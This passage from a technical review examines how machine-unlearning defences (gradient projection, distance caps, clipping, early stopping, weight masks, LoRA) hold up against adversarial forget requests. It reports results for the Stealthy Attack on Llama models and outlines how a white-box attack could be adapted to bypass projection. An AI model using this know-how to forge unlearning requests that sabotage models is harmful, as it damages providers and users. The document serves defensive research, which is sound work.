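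Zhou and colleagues argue that projection does not weaken forgetting, because it removes only the part of the update that interferes with retained data. One of their results shows that this part can be large. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B correctly answered 44.5% of questions about hazardous hacking knowledge. A weighted form of gradient ascent lowered this to 24.6%, but also reduced the model's MMLU score to 25.5%. Adding GU brought MMLU back up to 55.0%, but it also raised accuracy on the hacking questions to 38.2%, undoing about two thirds of the forgetting.

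The timing of the projection also matters. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) warns that projecting a freely trained update only at the end can severely weaken forgetting. It therefore applies the projection throughout training.

### Limits on size

GU's proof also bounds the harm that remains after projection. The bound is half the squared step size times the highest curvature times the squared length of the projected gradient. In the example, that is $\tfrac12\times0.1^2\times100\times1=0.5$, and a forged gradient that points in the steep direction can cause exactly that much harm. Shrinking the update would lower the bound even when the provider does not know which direction is dangerous.

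The simplest limit caps the distance between the new weights and the original ones. If the provider allows a distance $R$, the retain loss in the example can rise by at most $\tfrac12\times100\times R^2$, which is again 0.5 when $R=0.1$. An honest request that moves the weights the same distance along the flat direction would raise the loss by only 0.005. The cap bounds the damage, but an attacker can still reach that bound by moving the weights the full distance in the direction that raises the loss most.

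The provider would have to set $R$ to 0.01 to keep any possible request from raising the loss by more than 0.005. The honest request could then move the weights only a tenth as far as before, which might leave its data unforgotten. The provider also has to measure the distance from the original weights, because ten requests that each moved the weights 0.1 in the steep direction would together raise the loss by 50. But if all requests share one allowance, an attacker could use it up and leave none for anyone else.

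*Gradient clipping* limits each step by shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$, without changing its direction. This should help against images forged to have unusually long gradients, since the gradients from an honest request for images that the model classifies confidently would usually stay below the threshold. Clipping limits the total distance only if the provider also limits the number of steps. Adam largely cancels a uniform shrinking of the gradients, so a provider using Adam would be safer capping the change in the weights directly.

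The next table shows the results for clipping in GRU's experiments with gradient ascent on 5% of TOFU, using Llama 2 7B. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means a perfect match with a retrained model.

| Setting | Forget quality (log) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −32.1 | 0.633 |
| Gradient ascent alone | −16.9 | 0.000 |
| Clipping without projection | −20.8 | 0.000 |
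| Projection, $\tau=0.001$ | −29.7 | 0.633 |
| Projection, $\tau=0.01$ | −15.7 | 0.582 |
| Projection, $\tau=1$ | −8.6 | 0.581 |
| Projection, $\tau=10$ | −3.0 | 0.512 |

Clipping the weight update without projection did not preserve the model's utility, even for a legitimate forget request. With projection, the tightest clipping threshold preserved utility fully because the model had unlearned almost nothing.

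A related technique, *unlearning with control*, works like a distance cap that the provider sets after seeing the damage. The provider mixes the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ with the original weights $\theta_o$,

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_u+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o ,$$

and lowers $\alpha$ until utility is acceptable. In the example, cutting a rise of 0.5 back to 0.005 requires $\alpha=0.1$, which also discards most of the forgetting. The GRU paper includes a test of this on honest requests, using the small language model Phi-1.5 and 5% of TOFU. Before unlearning, log forget quality was −28.8. After gradient ascent and enough mixing to keep 95% of the original utility, it was −28.1. With GRU, it reached −18.8 at the same utility. The technique would respond to an attack that lowered the measured utility, but not to one that ruined the answers about a single TOFU author.

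Early stopping limits the number of steps. Hoang and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy on the forget set with accuracy on validation data, and Shamsian and colleagues stop once accuracy on the forget set has fallen to a target, often the original test accuracy. Neither rule can help when the first step does the damage, as it did with the forged images of Huang and colleagues. Early stopping may also overshoot. In the speech experiments, the researchers set training to stop when the error on the forgotten speaker reached 75%, but the error rose so quickly near the end that it finished at 96% on average.

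An attacker can influence when such a rule stops unlearning. The worst-case forget sets of Fan and colleagues consisted of ordinary images that even a retrained classifier labelled correctly. A provider that insisted on lowering accuracy on those images to the test level would have to keep unlearning after there was nothing left to forget, and would damage what the model knows about similar images. If the attacker instead pushed images just across the decision boundary, the rule would stop unlearning immediately, because the model already gets them wrong. With the Stealthy Attack, the damage starts too early for stopping to be reliable.

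### Limits on location

*SalUn* (2023) restricts unlearning to the weights that appear most relevant to the forget set. It computes the gradient of the forget loss for each weight and updates only the weights with the largest gradients. On image classifiers, the paper combines this weight mask with fine-tuning, random labels, gradient ascent and a method based on influence estimates. Random labels with the mask gave the best results.

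The mask depends on the forget set, so an attacker who chooses that set also influences which weights can change. Suppose each direction in the curvature example corresponds to one weight. If a tenth of the forget gradient's squared length lay in the steeper direction, the mask would select the flatter weight, and the rise in retain loss would fall from 0.055 to 0.0045. But if an attacker forged a gradient that pointed entirely in the steeper direction, the mask would select the steeper weight, and retain loss would still rise by 0.5.

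Using the retained data to choose which weights to freeze is more promising against an attacker. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes a method for language models that freezes the weights most critical to utility. In the example, it would freeze the steep weight, and the forged request would have no effect. But in real networks, a steep direction usually involves many weights. If it ran equally through two weights, freezing one would still leave a curvature of about 50 along the other.

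*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices, training only those two. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an update of rank 8 has about 65,500 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how many directions the update to each matrix can use, but training still determines which ones, and a single bad direction can be enough to damage the model.

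LoRA appears to be the only one of these limits that has been tested against an adversarial forget set. Ren and colleagues ran their Stealthy Attack on Llama 3.1 8B with rank-8 updates and a request to forget 10% of TOFU. The table gives ROUGE-L recall after an honest request and after the attack.

| Method | Prompts with the chosen words | Other prompts | Forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.737 → 0.093 | 0.728 → 0.546 | 0.478 → 0.354 |
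| NPO | 0.723 → 0.345 | 0.743 → 0.715 | 0.426 → 0.401 |
| "I don't know" | 0.655 → 0.379 | 0.814 → 0.825 | 0.023 → 0.057 |

With gradient difference, the attack did more damage than when all the weights could change, when the affected prompts scored 0.160. The model answered ordinary questions containing "please" far worse than the questions it was supposed to forget. With the other two methods, the attack did less damage than when all the weights could change, when the affected prompts scored 0.217 and 0.164, but it still cut the score on prompts with the chosen words by about half.

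Two of the methods also removed little of the targeted knowledge when restricted to low-rank updates. After an honest request, gradient difference left recall of the answers it was meant to remove at 0.478, compared with 0.005 when all the weights could change. A different learning rate or more steps might improve this, but they would also give an attacker a larger weight change to exploit.

### The attack that nobody seems to have run

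The experiments on GRU, OrthoGrad and GU used standard benchmarks or random and class-based deletions. Jasiorski and colleagues did consider attackers who choose what to delete, but they compared only retraining, SISA and two approximate methods based on estimates of curvature or sensitivity. None of these four methods projects the gradient, caps how far the weights move or masks the weights.

The white-box attack of Huang and colleagues, which steers the forget gradient along the direction $v$ in which the retain loss rises fastest, would be easy to adapt. If the provider multiplies the forget gradient by a projection matrix $P=I-QQ^{\top}$, the gradient for the attacker's search becomes

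$$\nabla_X L_r(\theta')=\eta\,\nabla_X\!\left[(Pv)^{\top}\nabla_\theta L_f(X;\theta)\right].$$

The attacker only has to replace $v$ with $Pv$, the part of the harmful direction that the projection does not remove. For a fixed mask, the attacker does the same by setting the entries of $v$ for the frozen weights to zero. The provider can make $P$ harder to predict by drawing a new retain batch for each request, so the attacker would have to find images that do damage across many possible batches.

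A convincing test would run this search at several request sizes and report accuracy for each class, including classes missing from the retain batch. For language models, the test could use the Stealthy Attack against GRU, GU and the null-space methods, with the attacker's words included in only some of the retain sets. The defences would first have to be equally good at forgetting the data in honest requests, because an update that hardly moves the weights would pass any test of damage.
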